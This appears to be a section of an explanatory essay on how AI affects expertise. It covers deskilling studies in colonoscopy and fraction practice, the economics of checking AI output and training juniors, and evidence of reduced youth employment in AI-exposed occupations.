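In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

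| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors improved by a statistically reliable amount with AI, but there was no clear sign that they kept the improvement.

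Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully when they alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once they know they no longer have it. The two studies also counted different things, so if the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas, the Norwegian trial would not have detected a similar lapse.

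Doctors might also benefit from practising some skills less. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths can spend more on inspecting blind spots in the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the program fails or misleads them. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their Polish study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

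### Telling learners how much they hand over

Learners might use AI even if schools and employers try to keep it from them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, looked for a way to protect learning while leaving the AI available. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction arithmetic problems, then take a six-question test without AI. During practice, most participants had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers only on request.

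After each practice problem, some participants received feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, along with a suggestion of something to notice about their understanding in the next problem. Others earned more points for using less help, with 10 for a correct answer after no more than a hint and 1 after asking for the full answer. Another group received both feedback and points.

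| Practice | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People who received the feedback asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided statistical test because they had predicted both effects. Both are statistically significant by that test, but narrowly miss significance by the more usual two-sided test. The points had no statistically significant effect on either outcome, and seem to have discouraged people from using the assistant, even for hints.

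The feedback raised people's performance only to about the level of those who had practised without AI. Using AI without feedback did not reliably harm performance, perhaps because fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for a full answer. Maier and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. Most of those students' conversations included a request for the solution, and the students later did worse in an exam than those who had practised without AI.

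A course in AI fluency could teach people to keep track of how much they hand over to AI, which would indirectly contribute to expertise. But relearning fractions in one session is very different from learning a profession, and the feedback did not make people better at predicting their own test scores.

Teachers can also have learners practise finding errors. Glickenstein proposes that doctoral students in mathematics find the first false step in a flawed proof or supply a missing hypothesis, and that timed qualifying exams normally exclude AI. The proposal comes without data, but one advantage of planted errors is that the teacher knows where they are, so students also learn about the ones they missed, which people reviewing AI output at work seldom do.

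### When checking becomes the scarce input

Employers have to decide whether such training is worth paying for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will become more valuable because AI makes work cheap to produce much faster than it makes work cheap to check. In their model,

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience.

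A programming mistake may show up in milliseconds, while the result of a venture capital investment takes years. Experienced people can often foresee the result, so they can check work faster, but they also earn more. If someone with twice the experience checks work in half the time but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

The cost of producing work with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, so Catalini and colleagues expect a growing number of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. A firm may sell the unchecked work anyway, because it keeps the profit while others bear part of the damage if the work is wrong.

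They also expect the supply of experience to shrink, because firms will give AI the routine work on which juniors used to learn. They call this the "missing junior loop", and in their model the experience gained in a year is proportional to

study^γ × practice^(1 − γ),

minus what people forget. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is high in fields that people can learn mostly from books. Practice includes both routine work and simulated work, with an hour in a poor simulator counting for less than an hour on the job. If γ is 0.5 and practice falls by three quarters, the same amount of study produces half as much new experience. People would have to study four times as much to make up for it, and with no practice at all, no amount of study would be enough.

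The formula assumes that practice is essential, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. It also treats every hour of routine work as equally useful, though a junior probably learns very little from writing a hundredth nearly identical report. AI could take over much of that repetition with little loss of learning, as long as juniors still did enough of the instructive work.

### Who pays for training

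Firms had a reason to train too few people even before AI. A firm that trains a junior bears the cost, but rivals can then hire the trained person without having paid for the training. The firm gains from taking on a junior only if

share of the later benefit that it keeps × later benefit > junior's pay − value of junior's work.

Suppose a junior earns $90,000 during training and does work worth $70,000, so the training costs the firm $20,000. The training later makes the junior worth an extra $150,000 to whoever employs them. Because the junior may leave or demand a raise, the firm expects to keep only 30% of that, or $45,000. That is still more than the $20,000 cost, so the firm hires the junior.

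Now suppose AI can do the same routine work for $10,000. The junior's work is then worth only $10,000, while the training costs $80,000. The firm stops hiring juniors, even though training each one would still produce $150,000 in benefits for $80,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could cut off the supply of experts without making experts any less valuable.

Juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, but many can't afford to. Firms could share the cost through an industry levy, or governments could subsidise training. Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to invest in simulated practice, which would let juniors learn without relying on the work that AI has taken over.

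### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records suggest that fewer young people are getting jobs in fields where AI can do much of the work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

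The 19% figure is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If their employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. Some of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that young people's employment was rising in jobs such as health aide while it fell in software development and customer service.

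Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by comparing firms. Those that had adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors than those that had not, mainly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more. Comparing firms helps rule out causes that affect the whole economy equally, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

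Higher interest rates are one rival explanation for the decline in entry-level employment. Rates rose sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive. Firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and this hurts young people most. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer new people afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment, but that existing evidence does not support them as a good explanation for the disproportionate decline among entry-level workers.

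The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other studies in the United States and Britain have found similar effects on hiring beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so it can't have caused much of a decline that began earlier. But a one-off correction after the pandemic would not easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but these comparisons can't establish how much.

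Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may hurt young workers more because it replaces codified knowledge, the kind learned from books. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge. If this is right, firms are keeping the people whose judgement they need but hiring fewer of those who would later take over from them.

### Could AI train experts faster?

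AI could also make a shortage of experts less likely by helping people learn. It can give a trainee more cases than a workplace would, including rare ones, and immediate feedback on each. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors designed around good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class.

Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, which Budzyń and colleagues also studied. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with an AI program and three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to take longer over each examination, so they may have learned to look carefully from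 the program's frequent alerts. But the doctors were not randomly assigned, and one or two unusually talented people could account for a difference between groups of three.

AI may help some learners and harm others. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, searched competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, those whose practice had shifted more towards this pattern tended to perform better without AI. Yao suggests that qualifying for the contest screened out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who used it to learn more. Employers could use tests without AI to find out which applicants have the skill, since AI-assisted work may look the same whether or not an applicant has it.

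Models may also improve before any shortage of experts becomes serious. In TasteVal, a model already chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts help train their own replacements whenever they correct a model's work, because the corrections become training data.

A shortage would also develop slowly. Suppose people take ten years to become experts and then work for another 30. If the number of people starting out fell by 19% in 2023 and stayed there, the number of experts would not start to fall until 2033, and by 2043 it would be only about 6% lower. Models have improved so much in the past three years that they may need far less human checking by then.

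But this calculation counts people without measuring how much they learn. If recruits hand most of their practice to AI, the shortage will be worse than calculated. The demand for checking may also grow as AI produces more work, in which case even today's number of experts would be too small. If a profession found in 2043 that it still needed more experts, the first new recruits would not be ready until 2053, unless AI had made training faster.
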